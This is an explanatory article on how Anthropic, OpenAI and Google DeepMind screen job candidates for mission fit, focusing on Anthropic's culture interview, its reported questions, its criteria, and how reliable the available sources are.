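# Mission and values interviews in hiring at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

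## What is a mission or values interview, and how much is known about it?

A mission or values interview is a job interview in which an employer tries to learn whether a candidate shares its purpose, separately from whether they can do the work. Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, gives one to every candidate and calls it the culture interview. In Axios' *Scoop*, a report of August 2026, one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic one day gave up AI on safety grounds and its stock fell to zero. The shares had no public price then, but Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned*, put the average stake of its 5,300 employees at more than $40 million at that price.

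OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also want people who share their mission, but look for them differently. All three are frontier labs, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Mission screening is the wider term for any step in hiring where a company judges whether a candidate shares or accepts its stated purpose. Much of it happens outside a dedicated interview.

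Companies outside the AI industry also hold mission or values interviews. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI is piloting a 'mission interview' for candidates*, compares the practice with Amazon's use of "bar raisers", interviewers from outside the hiring team who check candidates against company-wide principles. AI companies are unusual in the purpose they require candidates to share. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic warns of "unprecedented risks to humanity" from the technology it is hiring people to build.

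### The three missions

OpenAI's *About* page gives the company's mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but definitions vary, even within OpenAI. Its 2018 Charter, which describes how it would pursue AGI, defines the term as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The About page defines it as systems "generally smarter than humans". Whether a candidate "believes in AGI" can therefore depend on which definition the interviewer has in mind. For example, a candidate could think that current models are already smarter than most people but deny that they can do most paid work on their own.

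OpenAI's mission sentence does not mention safety. Gioino (2026) reported that the company removed the safety language when it restructured as a for-profit business. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, followed the wording through OpenAI's tax filings and found that the 2024 version cut a statement of several sentences down to one. The mission itself changed less than this suggests, since the Charter's mission sentence did not contain the word "safe" either (it came in the sentence after). OpenAI still uses the older language when recruiting. According to its *Interview guide*, the company seeks people "passionate about collaboratively building safe AGI for all of humanity".

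Google DeepMind's mission is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". The company puts this statement at the top of its careers page, *Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity*, and even on promotional pages such as *Finding humour in AI*. The mission statement does not mention AGI. Elsewhere on its site, the company says AGI could bring "one of the greatest transformations in history", but does not define the term.

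Anthropic words its mission in several ways. In job advertisements such as *Recruiter, AI Research*, the mission is to create "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems". On the website for its share sale, Anthropic describes itself as dedicated to securing AI's benefits and mitigating its risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the listing, gives the version with legal force: "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance a stated public purpose against the financial interests of its stockholders and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The purpose has changed little since the company began. Willison (2026) found one change of wording in its incorporation documents after 2021, when the stated aim was the "cultural, social and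 technological improvement of humanity".

Only OpenAI's mission is explicitly about AGI, so someone who thinks AGI is a muddled idea could sincerely share Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's official mission.

### Where in hiring a company can judge it

All three companies hire in much the same order: an application, a call with a recruiter, tests of skill, a final round of interviews, then a decision and an offer. At OpenAI the final round typically takes four to six hours, with four to six interviewers. Google DeepMind estimates in its guide for candidates that the whole process takes four to ten weeks. The information about Anthropic's sequence comes from candidates. *I failed my Anthropic interview and came to tell you all about* describes an hour of live coding and then a final round in three parts: a short research brainstorm, a five-hour take-home assignment with a review, and an hour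 on culture. Anthropic also contacted the candidate's references during the process.

Mission can come into the hiring process at five points, starting with the application form. Willison (2025) recorded a question from Anthropic's form in February 2025, "Why do you want to work at Anthropic?" Beside it, the company wrote that it valued the response highly and that great answers were often 200 to 400 words long. Anthropic at first forbade applicants to use AI on the form because, according to a spokesperson, it wanted to assess their "genuine interest and motivations" (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic issues ironic warning to job applicants*). By July 2025, it allowed applicants to refine their answers with Claude after writing a first draft themselves (Anthropic, 2025, *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*). A well-written answer is probably weaker evidence of motivation than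 it used to be.

A referral can include a judgment about mission before any recruiter has spoken to the candidate. Google DeepMind staff may refer only people they know directly, and must be able to vouch for the person's work and their "alignment to our mission and values". Friends and former colleagues therefore do part of the screening. They have known the candidate for longer than any interviewer will, but they may also want to do them a favour.

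The next stage is a call with a recruiter, where OpenAI advises candidates to be ready to discuss their "motivations and goals". The call may instead be with a "sourcer", who looks for promising people. At an event, an OpenAI sourcer said that sourcers guide candidates through the early interviews and recruiters take over for the final round and the offer. The sourcer said both aim to hire exceptional people who align with the mission. Anthropic also asks technical candidates what motivates them and non-technical candidates what draws them to the work.

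The companies differ most in their use of a dedicated interview. Anthropic has a culture interview. OpenAI began piloting a "mission interview" in October 2026, starting with candidates for marketing and human resources. Google DeepMind once had a similar interview. *Applying for technical roles*, an undated post by Behbahani, Parkyn and Rosca, describes a culture interview, which was a last conversation with the recruitment team about "DeepMind's culture and mission". The company's current guide does not include this stage. It describes competency interviews, in which candidates give examples of past job-related behaviour that are scored against set criteria, and it advises candidates to think about how the mission "resonates with you personally".

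Finally, the terms of the offer can affect who accepts a job. Anthropic does not negotiate pay, according to an Axios source, and it matches employees' donations of their own equity one for one, up to a quarter of the grant. A fixed offer may put off people who care most about money, and donation matching may attract people who care about something else. But the fixed offer has made so many people rich that taking a job at Anthropic in 2026 is hardly a sacrifice, so accepting one reveals little about why a person wants it.

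### What "mission fit" can mean

Recruiters talk of "alignment" or "fit" as if it were one quality. It is at least four:

1. Belief in AGI. The candidate thinks AGI is achievable, and near.
2. Belief in catastrophic risk. The candidate thinks advanced AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.
3. Endorsement of the strategy. The candidate thinks that this company, acting as it does, makes the outcome better.
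4. Character. The candidate is honest and cooperative.

A person can have any of these without the others. The most awkward case for a safety-minded employer is the applicant who thinks catastrophe so likely that nobody should build frontier models at all. That applicant takes the risks at least as seriously as Anthropic does, but would still be a poor fit, because Anthropic's strategy is to build the models. *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among Anthropic's values. The idea is that a careful company at the front of the field can make its competitors match its standards. Fore reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". The OpenAI Charter similarly states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge, because policy and safety advocacy alone "would be insufficient".

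The reverse also happens, presumably more often. An engineer may think the company is a good influence on the industry but that talk of extinction is overblown. Anthropic's advertisement for a research recruiter would not exclude such a person. It requires a "realistic assessment" of AI's risks and limitations and a passion for its potential, but lists a deep interest in safety research only among the things strong candidates "may also" bring.

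Endorsement of the strategy goes out of date faster than the rest, because companies change their plans. Euronews (2026) compared OpenAI's Charter with its 2026 principles and concluded that AGI had gone from being the whole focus to one part of a wider rollout of AI. People who joined in 2018 because of the Charter therefore endorsed a somewhat different company.

Candidates can show character without having an opinion about AI. Google DeepMind wants "intellectual honesty", meaning that candidates should admit when they don't have an answer. OpenAI lists openness to feedback. Anthropic's interviewers ask about a moral quandary the candidate has faced, which a nurse or an accountant could answer as well as a machine-learning researcher. Character can also conflict with the other kinds of fit. A candidate who admits that they would be upset if their stock became worthless is being honest,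 but may also be showing that the mission does not come first for them.

It is often unclear, perhaps even to the interviewer, which of the four a given question tests. OpenAI's stated policy for its pilot is that there is no "right" answer and that disagreement is welcome. Taken at face value, that means candidates can't be scored on whether they believe in AGI or in catastrophe, only on the quality of their judgment.

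### How far to trust the sources

The companies' own pages contain no marking schemes or pass rates for these interviews, so most claims about what interviewers look for are inferred from weaker evidence. The sources can be roughly ranked by reliability.

Official pages rank highest as sources because the company is accountable for them. They are useful for learning the order of stages and the rules, but they mislead when they omit details or are out of date. Anthropic's careers page uses the word "mission" six times but does not mention the culture interview. DeepMind's post about its culture interview is still online, with no warning that the process may have changed.

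Statements by named people are nearly as good, though the speaker is usually recruiting. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in a video for the investment firm Bain Capital that the company had used a culture interview "since day one". She was in a position to know, and the claim is specific enough for a former colleague to contradict. Statements of intent, such as OpenAI's about welcoming scepticism, deserve less weight, because a spokesperson can describe what interviewers are supposed to do without knowing what they reward.

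Press reports that rely on anonymous sources come next. Only the reporter knows who the sources are. Axios' account of Anthropic is the most informative of these reports. A former employee told Axios that the company suggests questions without fully scripting them, which could explain why some applicants remember a stock crash and others a vaguer question about safety and revenue. Two former employees said the question had not previously been part of the process. Other outlets rewrote the story, but their versions don't count as separate sources and may be less accurate. Outlook Business, for example, wrote that the two former employees "disputed" that the question is part of Anthropic's hiring process at all, a different claim that would undermine Axios' report if true.

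Paid interview coaches know a good deal about what candidates go through, but they profit from making the interview sound hard. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reports that some candidates spend thousands of dollars on preparation. IGotAnOffer, a company that sells coaching, sorts Anthropic's culture questions into five types, one of them "AI safety reasoning". The scheme may well be useful for practice, but it doesn't independently confirm the questions candidates have posted on Glassdoor, an anonymous employer-review site, because the company built it from those posts. One expert the company quotes on what Anthropic wants is a former Amazon executive who has coached Anthropic candidates.

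The least reliable sources are anonymous posts on Glassdoor and on Blind, a discussion site for employees. Nobody checks that the writer had the interview. One Glassdoor post about a Google DeepMind interview in London in 2024 is barely intelligible. Two others on the site differ about the stages: a candidate from 2023 lists a "culture fit" interview, and one from 2026 mentions none. That might reflect a change of policy, a difference between roles or forgetting. Longer accounts are better, if only because the writer sometimes corrects them later. The rejected Anthropic candidate quoted above tried again in 2025, found an early stage much easier, and added a note advising readers to be skeptical of the original complaint.

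This ranking puts the sources closest to the interview near the bottom. Candidates heard the questions, so a dozen consistent posts on Blind may be better evidence of the wording than anything official. But those posts are very weak evidence of why someone was rejected. Anthropic gives no feedback on interviews and asks most unsuccessful candidates to wait twelve months before they reapply. Google DeepMind promises "interview feedback", which may mean only the result, and has candidates sign a non-disclosure agreement before they start. A rejected candidate who blames an answer about the stock price is therefore guessing, since their code could just as easily have been the reason.

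## How does Anthropic's culture interview work?

Anthropic's culture interview lasts about an hour and takes place near the end of the hiring process. An employee nominated for the task asks about the candidate's values, ethical dilemmas they have faced and, reportedly, their view of the risks of AI. A poor result usually ends the application, even if the candidate did well on the technical tests.

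Anthropic itself has published few of these details. Many come from a May 2026 Bloomberg Businessweek feature, which other outlets retold with small differences. The rest come from Anthropic's staff and candidates.

### Who takes it, and when

Every candidate at Anthropic has a "universal culture interview", whatever the role, according to Nick Lewis, who heads recruiting for the company's "go-to-market" jobs (sales and related work). Lewis made this statement, the clearest on record, in SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), an interview on the venture capital firm's website. Because Lewis hires salespeople, this is good evidence that the interview isn't only for researchers who will make decisions about safety. Axios reported the same a year later.

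In practice, "every candidate" seems to mean everyone who gets far enough in the process. In *I failed my Anthropic interview*, the anonymous blogger Fail. Learn. Repeat. (2025) reports passing two coding rounds but never reaching the hour on culture, because Anthropic cancelled the rest of the final round after a research brainstorm went badly. The order may differ for other jobs, but if the culture interview usually comes this late, most people who fail it have already done work that Anthropic liked. Rejecting them would mean losing capable recruits, which suggests that Anthropic takes the interview seriously.

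Anthropic also checks character through references. Former colleagues, like staff who make referrals, have firsthand knowledge of the candidate that an interviewer lacks. Anthropic asked the blogger's referees for written comments around the time of the second coding round, then arranged to call them during the final round. About an hour after the failed brainstorm, it told the referees that the calls were no longer needed.

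### Who asks the questions, and who decides

According to *万亿美元AI公司，面试时禁止使用AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the interviewer can come from any department, so someone in marketing may score an engineering candidate. A plausible reason is that an interviewer from another department isn't tempted to overlook a weak answer to fill a vacancy, as the hiring manager is.

Lewis said that Anthropic's interviewers need at least 30 days at the company and must complete "rigorous, multi-stage training" in its culture and values. Lewis was talking about interviewers in general, so the requirements for culture interviewers may be stricter. Still, 30 days is short, and Anthropic's growth makes it likely that many interviewers are fairly new. *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026), an article in the Turkish newspaper Gazete Oksijen, cites Anthropic's prospectus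 as showing that staff rose from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026. More than four in five employees had therefore been there for less than two years. The company was adding about 200 people a month, each of whom had presumably passed a culture interview, and other candidates must have failed one.

A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Unless only its longest-serving staff conduct culture interviews, some of those newer employees are now assessing candidates' motives.

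The culture interview is only partly structured, because interviewers work from suggested questions and not a full script. In a fully structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and is scored on the same scale. SignalFire reports that Anthropic uses Claude to draft interview plans and questions, though not to make hiring decisions. SignalFire's talent partner, Heather Doshay, also mentions "scorecard calibration" as part of Anthropic's preparation, which usually means getting interviewers to agree on what each score stands for. If culture interviewers do this too, they apply shared criteria in their own words. Candidates' scores are then harder to compare than in a fixed interview, but the interviewer can follow up on an answer that sounds hollow.

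Accounts differ on how much a low score matters. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, which summarises the Bloomberg feature, says failing "pretty much kills your chances of getting the job". Huxiu, which seems to draw on the same feature, says the interviewer has a veto, so a low score means rejection even for someone who passed every technical round.

A formal veto would make an interviewer's misreading of one conversation final, even if a manager who had seen the candidate's work disagreed. The claim that such a veto exists comes from a secondhand account. Lewis was vaguer on the record, saying that Anthropic is "comfortable turning away even top-tier talent" who don't connect deeply with its mission and values. It is fairly safe to conclude that a low score alone can rule out a candidate, but it is unclear whether anyone at Anthropic can overrule the interviewer.

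### An old interview with a newer question

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, introduced the interview when the company began. She had already led recruiting at Stripe, a payments company, and at OpenAI. Her "since day one" remark comes from a video published with Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup’s Culture in Hypergrowth* (2024), which also gives her view of the interview's purpose. She said it helped with "communicating to candidates who we are" and with finding out how they would work with others at Anthropic. Neither purpose requires a candidate to hold a particular view about AI.

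She advised other founders to write their values down early, with examples of what each looks like in practice. Words such as "kind" and "direct" are too vague on their own, because what one person considers kind another may consider direct. She considers a value useful if people leave the room saying they will do something differently because of it. She said companies should then decide how to assess each value and be as objective as they can. Otherwise, she warned, hiring comes down to "a lot of vibes", and interviewers pick people who resemble themselves.

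Her account is a recollection by someone with an interest in the story, but the later reports don't contradict it. The two former employees who spoke to Axios disputed only how old the stock price question is. Axios also found posts on Blind suggesting candidates were getting that question in 2025. If all of these people are right, the interview dates from Anthropic's founding and the question was added later, by 2025.

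Anthropic's growing wealth probably explains the addition. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Dario Amodei was worried that the company's "enormous financial incentives" would make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the mission. In the company's early days, applicants who mainly wanted money had safer options. By 2026 Anthropic was one of the best places in the world to get rich, so it had a new reason to ask about money directly.

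Anthropic's careers page doesn't describe the interview, so people deciding whether to apply can learn little about it there. The company probably isn't trying to keep it secret, since Lewis said that candidates receive detailed preparation materials and know about the interview structure and the "focus on mission alignment" in advance.

### Rejections and offers

Anthropic gives no feedback, so a candidate who fails the culture interview won't learn why. Candidates usually have to wait 12 months to try again, but Anthropic allows an earlier attempt if something "materially changes about your experience or skills". An engineer who failed the coding test can meet that condition by getting better at coding. It's less clear what change a candidate who failed on values could cite, and someone who returned within months with different values might look suspicious.

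The wait may not be strict, since *Fail. Learn. Repeat.* reports retaking the first coding test within about seven months of the post about the rejection. But the original interview could have been some months before that post.

Anthropic can refuse to negotiate pay with successful candidates because most accept its offers and its salaries are high. SignalFire put its offer acceptance rate in July 2025 at 88% for technical jobs and 95% for sales and related ones, and The Decoder reports salaries of up to $850,000 before equity. The company is more flexible about timing, and its careers page tells candidates to take their time and finish any other interviews under way. This suits an employer that cares about motives, since someone who chooses Anthropic while holding a rival's offer reveals more about their motives than someone who accepts before a deadline.

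### What Anthropic says it looks for

The best official guide to the criteria is the list of seven values on Anthropic's careers page. The page doesn't say that interviewers score candidates against the list, but Daniela Amodei's advice to founders was to put a company's values into its interviews. The values are a mixture of beliefs about AI and ordinary virtues:

| Value | What it asks of staff | What it concerns |
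|---|---|---|
| Act for the global good | Aim for the best long-run outcome for humanity, and be bold about it | Character, plus a belief that AI could change the course of history |
| Hold light and shade | Keep both the possible harms and the possible benefits of AI in view | Belief about AI |
| Be good to our users | Be generous to customers, policy-makers, colleagues and anyone the technology affects | Character |
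| Ignite a race to the top on safety | Set standards of safety that other developers have to match | Belief about strategy |
| Do the simple thing that works | Look for the simplest solution and care about impact, not sophistication | Working style |
| Be helpful, honest, and harmless | Speak kindly and directly, assume good intentions and repair relationships | Character |
| Put the mission first | Let the mission settle conflicts between goals | Commitment to the company's purpose |

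Of Anthropic's seven values, "Hold light and shade" comes closest to requiring an opinion about catastrophic risk, and that opinion is moderate. It excludes people who think AI is harmless or who see no good in it, but allows almost any estimate in between. None of the seven values mentions AGI.

In public, Anthropic's leaders talk much more about character than about beliefs. Daniela Amodei told ABC News in February 2026 that the company wants good communicators who are "kind and compassionate and curious" and like helping others (Business Today, 2026). She was answering a question about whether AI would replace workers, so she had a reason to stress human qualities, and the ones she named are not specific to AI companies.

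Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gave a list of three traits at a conference in June 2026. Burleigh (2026), in *The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for*, reports them as follows:

- Generalists. Cherny wants people who know more than engineering, for instance engineers who also understand design or product work.
- Low ego. Staff should feel safe releasing an idea that might turn out to be bad, because "it's okay to be wrong".
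- Empiricists. They learn from data and drop an idea they thought was brilliant when a customer shows them it doesn't work.

Someone who thinks AI risk is nonsense could have all three qualities, and they aren't unique to AI companies. Burleigh found the same dislike of big egos at the soda company Olipop and the fashion house Chanel. Cherny was describing good colleagues on a product team, and may not have had the culture interview in mind.

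Dario Amodei described his own hiring criteria in November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, in a live conversation with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan. The headline of Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei reveals four types of people he refuses* (2026) presents his remarks as a list of people to avoid, even when they are highly skilled. Gazete Oksijen, citing Business Insider, also reports that he prefers people with low egos who work well in a team and care about the public good. According to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Anthropic News* (2026), he said that Anthropic had rejected many very talented people on these grounds, which matches what Lewis had said a year earlier about turning away top talent.

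The most frequently mentioned criterion is low ego. Cherny and Dario Amodei both named it, and Anthropic calls itself a "high-trust, low-ego organization" on its careers page. Concern for the public good is closer to the mission, but it isn't a belief about AI, since a doctor who has never thought about AI could have plenty of it.

Lewis came closest to requiring a belief, saying that Anthropic wants people who "genuinely want to help the world navigate AI's transformation safely". To want that, a person has to think that AI will transform the world and that the change could go badly. The requirement on the careers page for non-technical jobs is weaker, a "genuine interest in the mission". People can be interested in a mission without being convinced by it, and it would make sense to hold a payroll clerk to a looser standard than an alignment researcher. But both would face the same kind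 of interview, and it isn't clear from the public criteria whether the pass mark differs.

### Why the company goes to this trouble

Dario Amodei's main argument for caring about who joins Anthropic is about how to run a large company. On a podcast in February 2026, he estimated that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time keeping the company's culture healthy. By November, his estimate was 40% to 50%, according to Gazete Oksijen, but that covered both talent and culture, so it may not be an increase. Much of this time is spent talking to current employees.

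Quiroz-Gutierrez sets out the reasoning most fully in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*. Anthropic has grown too big for Amodei, its chief executive, to weigh in on every technical and product decision, so he concentrates on making the mission clear and keeping employees from working against one another, as he says they do at some other AI companies. This only works if employees trust each other's motives. Amodei thinks Anthropic has done "an extraordinarily good job, even if not perfect" of giving everyone faith that their colleagues are there "for the right reason".

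He maintains this partly by speaking frankly. Every two weeks he talks to the company for an hour, working from a three- or four-page document, about subjects from product strategy to geopolitics. Staff call the meeting a "Dario Vision Quest". He also answers questions and posts his thoughts on Slack. In a remark that Fortune (2026) quoted in February, he said this frankness depends on hiring, because "if you have a company of people who you trust", you can be "entirely unfiltered" with them.

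This is a good argument for hiring trustworthy people, but a weaker one for hiring people who agree with Anthropic about AI. To speak freely in front of 5,300 employees, a chief executive mostly needs them to keep what he says private and to assume that he means it. A discreet sceptic would keep his remarks private, but might not assume that he means them. Amodei's reasoning therefore fits the emphasis on character in his and Cherny's lists better than a test of beliefs.

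Another reason to favour character is that Anthropic's plans change. In 2026 it dropped a pledge not to train its AI past a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company blamed competition and a lack of regulation, while critics thought it was drifting from its original purpose. An employee hired for agreeing with the old policy might well have felt betrayed, while one who trusted the leadership's motives would at least have listened to the explanation. However, that trust would also be useful to a company that was abandoning its mission.

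Dario Amodei also uses hiring to put pressure on competitors. When a candidate accepts an offer because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Fore reports that he described this habit in a blog post in November 2026 and, in more detail, at a conference in 2024. At the conference, he said he tells recruits to write a list of their reasons and take it to the competitor. After five such lists, he said, the other company "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing as Anthropic.

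If this works, hiring is part of the "race to the top", because each recruit who cares about safety gives a rival a reason to copy Anthropic. Amodei says the practice has often led other companies to look more closely at Anthropic's policies, but this is his own account, and rivals had other reasons to watch a successful competitor. The tactic also depends on rivals believing the recruit. The average employee's stake is now worth tens of millions of dollars, so a rival who reads that someone joined Anthropic for its safety policies can easily suspect that the shares were the real reason.

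## What are Anthropic's candidates asked, and does it matter what they believe?

Anthropic's interviewers worry that a new recruit may mostly want the shares, and the most widely reported question in the culture interview addresses this directly. Others cover moral conflicts, unusual beliefs and the candidate's objections to Anthropic. None of the reported questions is about whether AGI is possible or how soon it will come. It is less clear whether candidates have to be worried about AI, and about the right dangers.

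### The stock falling to zero

The question has at least two versions. In the version an applicant described to Axios, candidates must say how they would feel if Anthropic's stock fell to zero because the company had abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons. The other, milder version is about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue. The two former employees who said the question wasn't asked in the past may have left before 2025, when candidates on Blind reported getting it.

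The versions of the question aren't equally demanding. Plenty of people would accept lower revenue for the sake of safety, as they would at a carmaker or a drug company. Losing everything is harder to accept. A candidate who thinks the talk of catastrophe is overblown would think the company had destroyed itself for no reason, and might be angry about that even if they cared little for money. So the question partly tests what the candidate believes about AI, as well as how greedy they are.

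The best record of a candidate's answer is a post on Blind. The writer told the interviewer "I would not be happy if the stock went to 0", and added that they would want to do the most good and remain ethical "while building a sustaining business". The writer reported that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer."

The candidate's answer had two parts, and the interviewer may have disliked either of them, so the reaction doesn't establish that Anthropic punishes honesty about money. The first part was that the candidate wouldn't be happy to see their shares become worthless. Hardly anyone would be, and an applicant who claimed otherwise would be hard to believe. The second part was that Anthropic should try to be both safe and profitable, which avoids the dilemma because the scenario supposes that it can't be both. It would have been just as honest, and more informative, to say that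 they would be miserable about the money and still think the decision was right. The post records only how the interviewer seemed to react, and Axios does not report whether the candidate got the job.

Anthropic has faced smaller versions of this choice in public. It refused a deal that would have given the US military unfettered use of its technology, and lost government contracts as a result. It also limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity work, over safety concerns. Axios points out that neither decision clearly cost the company money overall. After the dispute with the military, the Claude app rose to the top of the US app store charts. A candidate who cited these cases would be praising easier decisions than the one in the question.

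The stock market listing has made the scenario less abstract. Fore reports that it created hundreds of millionaires, and candidates can now look up the price of the shares they are asked to imagine losing.

### A moral quandary

Interviewers also ask candidates about a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it. Exponent's *Get a Job at Anthropic*, a guide from a company that sells interview preparation, gives one wording as "Tell me about a time you had a moral conflict with the work." The interviewer then asks whom the candidate talked to and what that person said that changed the candidate's mind.

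The follow-up assumes that the candidate raised the problem with someone and then changed their mind. A person who resigned in protest, or who reported their employer to a regulator, has a better story about integrity but would have to correct that assumption before telling it. If Exponent has the wording right, interviewers want to know how someone behaves when they object to something and whether a colleague can persuade them, and they may not be looking for the person with the strictest conscience.

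Exponent's *Anthropic Culture Guide*, which draws on six candidates' interviews, includes a blunter version of the question, about whether the candidate would do work that conflicted with their morals, and why.

Candidates describe persistent questioning. According to Exponent, interviewers follow up three or four levels deep on each answer, and one candidate compared it to facing a legal team. A recruiter may warn candidates that "we will ask you something which might make you uncomfortable." In Exponent's *Software Engineer, Safeguards Interview Experience*, a senior engineer describes the hour as "almost like a therapy session" because the interviewers kept asking how the engineer had felt, not just what the engineer had done. The engineer thought anyone who had been to a therapist would find the interview much easier to pass, but had not yet received a result.

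Kevin Landucci, a career coach in California, recommends showing real discomfort. Huxiu reports that he tells candidates to pick a dilemma serious enough to make them hesitate but not so serious that it would have shaken the company, such as a disputed decision about user data. This is sensible advice, and it would work equally well for someone with no opinion about AI. The dilemma question therefore seems to test character, and perhaps self-knowledge, but hardly belief.

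### An unusual belief

Daniela Amodei described one of her favourite interview questions on a podcast. According to Huxiu, she asks candidates what unusual beliefs they hold, and for an uncomfortable situation in which they stuck to one. Huxiu interprets this to mean that she doesn't care what the belief is, only whether the candidate can stick to it when challenged and explain why.

The form of the question supports this, since the candidate chooses the belief, which could be about animal welfare or the right way to test software. Some choices are safer than others, though. Most people would find it odd to say that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so defending that belief in an interview elsewhere would take courage. It wouldn't at Anthropic, where the belief is close to orthodoxy because Dario Amodei wrote in a 2022 internal memo that truly capable AI "seems more powerful/dangerous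 than nuclear weapons." The Washington Post found the memo in court records, and Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the newspaper's story at length.

A related question makes it harder for candidates to repeat what the interviewer already thinks. In Glassdoor's *GTM Manager Interview* (2025), a candidate who later accepted a job in sales and marketing reports being asked "who do you respect/admire but disagree with their values?" To answer well, the candidate has to be fair to someone they think is wrong. Exponent's culture guide also lists a question about a time when the candidate disagreed with someone and later realised that the other person was right. Someone who never concedes a point would struggle to answer it, even if they had done well on the question about unusual beliefs.

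### Criticism of Anthropic

Interviewers also invite criticism of the company. According to Exponent, they ask, "What concerns do you have with our mission?" Landucci says a well-argued challenge to Anthropic, or to the way it pursues its mission, counts strongly in a candidate's favour. The engineer who compared the interview to therapy agreed that it helps to be a little sceptical instead of giving a generic "I love your mission".

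Candidates don't have to agree with all of Anthropic's methods, but they must show that they take its values seriously, according to Pelaez in *Anthropic Culture Interview (questions and prep)*, a guide published by the coaching firm IGotAnOffer.

One candidate might object that Anthropic is building dangerous systems too fast, and another that it exaggerates the danger. Both are thinking for themselves, but the first shares Anthropic's fears and applies them more strictly than the company does. An interviewer who welcomes that objection won't necessarily welcome the suggestion that the fears are mistaken. The coaches don't distinguish between the two, and Pelaez's example, the trade-off between speed and safety, is a criticism that a worried person would make. So the evidence that interviewers reward dissent is fairly good, but it is mostly about dissent over methods.

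### Questions about AI itself

Some interviewers do ask about AI directly. The questions that Pelaez gathered from Glassdoor include "What do you think could happen if AI weren't monitored or safe?", which is hard to answer without some opinion about what could go wrong. Another is "What would you do if AI were starting to feel sad?" The Washington Post lists the idea that Claude might be conscious among the beliefs that Anthropic's staff treat as obvious, so this question may be less whimsical than it sounds.

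Pelaez's list mixes questions from the culture interview with others that surely come from technical rounds, such as how to design an experiment that tests a language model for bias.

Exponent reports that recruiters send candidates blog posts and documents about Anthropic's approach to safety before interviews, and that interviewers later ask candidates what they thought of the material. 星島日報's *Anthropic爆驚人內幕 「企業文化如邪教」* (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper's retelling of the Washington Post's story, is much more hostile. It describes required reading built around two long essays by Dario Amodei, and interviewers who question candidates on his ideas as if testing them on doctrine.

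The reading is probably a real part of the process, since both sources describe the same procedure even though one sells interview preparation and the other is written to make the company look ridiculous. They differ on what makes a good answer. Exponent tells candidates to form their own opinions, while the newspaper describes a check on how well they have absorbed the chief executive's. An interviewer could want some of both, since it is hard to disagree intelligently with an essay without understanding it.

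In an older account, Glassdoor's *Software Engineer Interview* (2023), an unsuccessful candidate reports discomfort at "various questions about my personal beliefs on effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the most serious dangers to humanity. The post is good evidence that some interviewers in 2023 asked about convictions not directly connected to writing code, but it doesn't show which answer they preferred. The company might have seen effective altruists as natural recruits, or it could have been checking that it wasn't hiring only from one movement. The later accounts don't mention effective altruism.

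### Candidates who did not get the job

A rejection usually has several possible explanations. According to Exponent, Anthropic holds its system design, coding and culture interviews on the first day of the final round and makes one decision about whether the candidate continues. A candidate rejected at that stage could have failed any of the three.

The account most relevant to belief comes from a researcher who interviewed in 2025, as reported by Bloomberg and retold by Huxiu. The interviewer asked one question after another and cut in whenever an answer stopped adding information. The researcher talked about concrete, present-day risks, such as people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. The interviewer apparently found these concerns too superficial, and the researcher did not pass.

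Huxiu concludes that Anthropic regards emotional dependence as a side effect of AI rather than a fundamental danger, so candidates who talk only about product problems are at a disadvantage. That may well be right. In the 2022 memo, Dario Amodei put the chance that AGI would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it at 20 to 30 percent, and attachment to a chatbot can seem minor by comparison.

But the researcher could only infer what the interviewer thought, and the interviewer may have interrupted because the answers were repetitive. Concern for lonely users also fits Anthropic's published values, which include being good to anyone the technology affects. The account shows that a candidate raised a near-term harm and failed, but not whether they failed because of it or whether a better argument for the same concern would have succeeded.

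An Anthropic hiring manager texted a candidate who was rejected in spring 2026 that the culture interview was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". The Washington Post saw a screenshot and published the remark in November 2026. 星島日報 adds that the candidate had reached the last stage and failed the culture interview, so the interview was probably the reason for the rejection in this case.

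The message is unusual evidence because its author worked for Anthropic and wasn't writing for the public. It is also a joke, probably a kind one meant to console somebody the manager would have liked to hire. It suggests that at least one insider thought the interview tested devotion as well as good character. But people call a group a cult either because its members must believe particular things or because they must commit themselves completely, and the message doesn't show which the manager meant. The word was already in use, and The Information, a technology news site, reported that some researchers describe Anthropic's workforce as "cultish".

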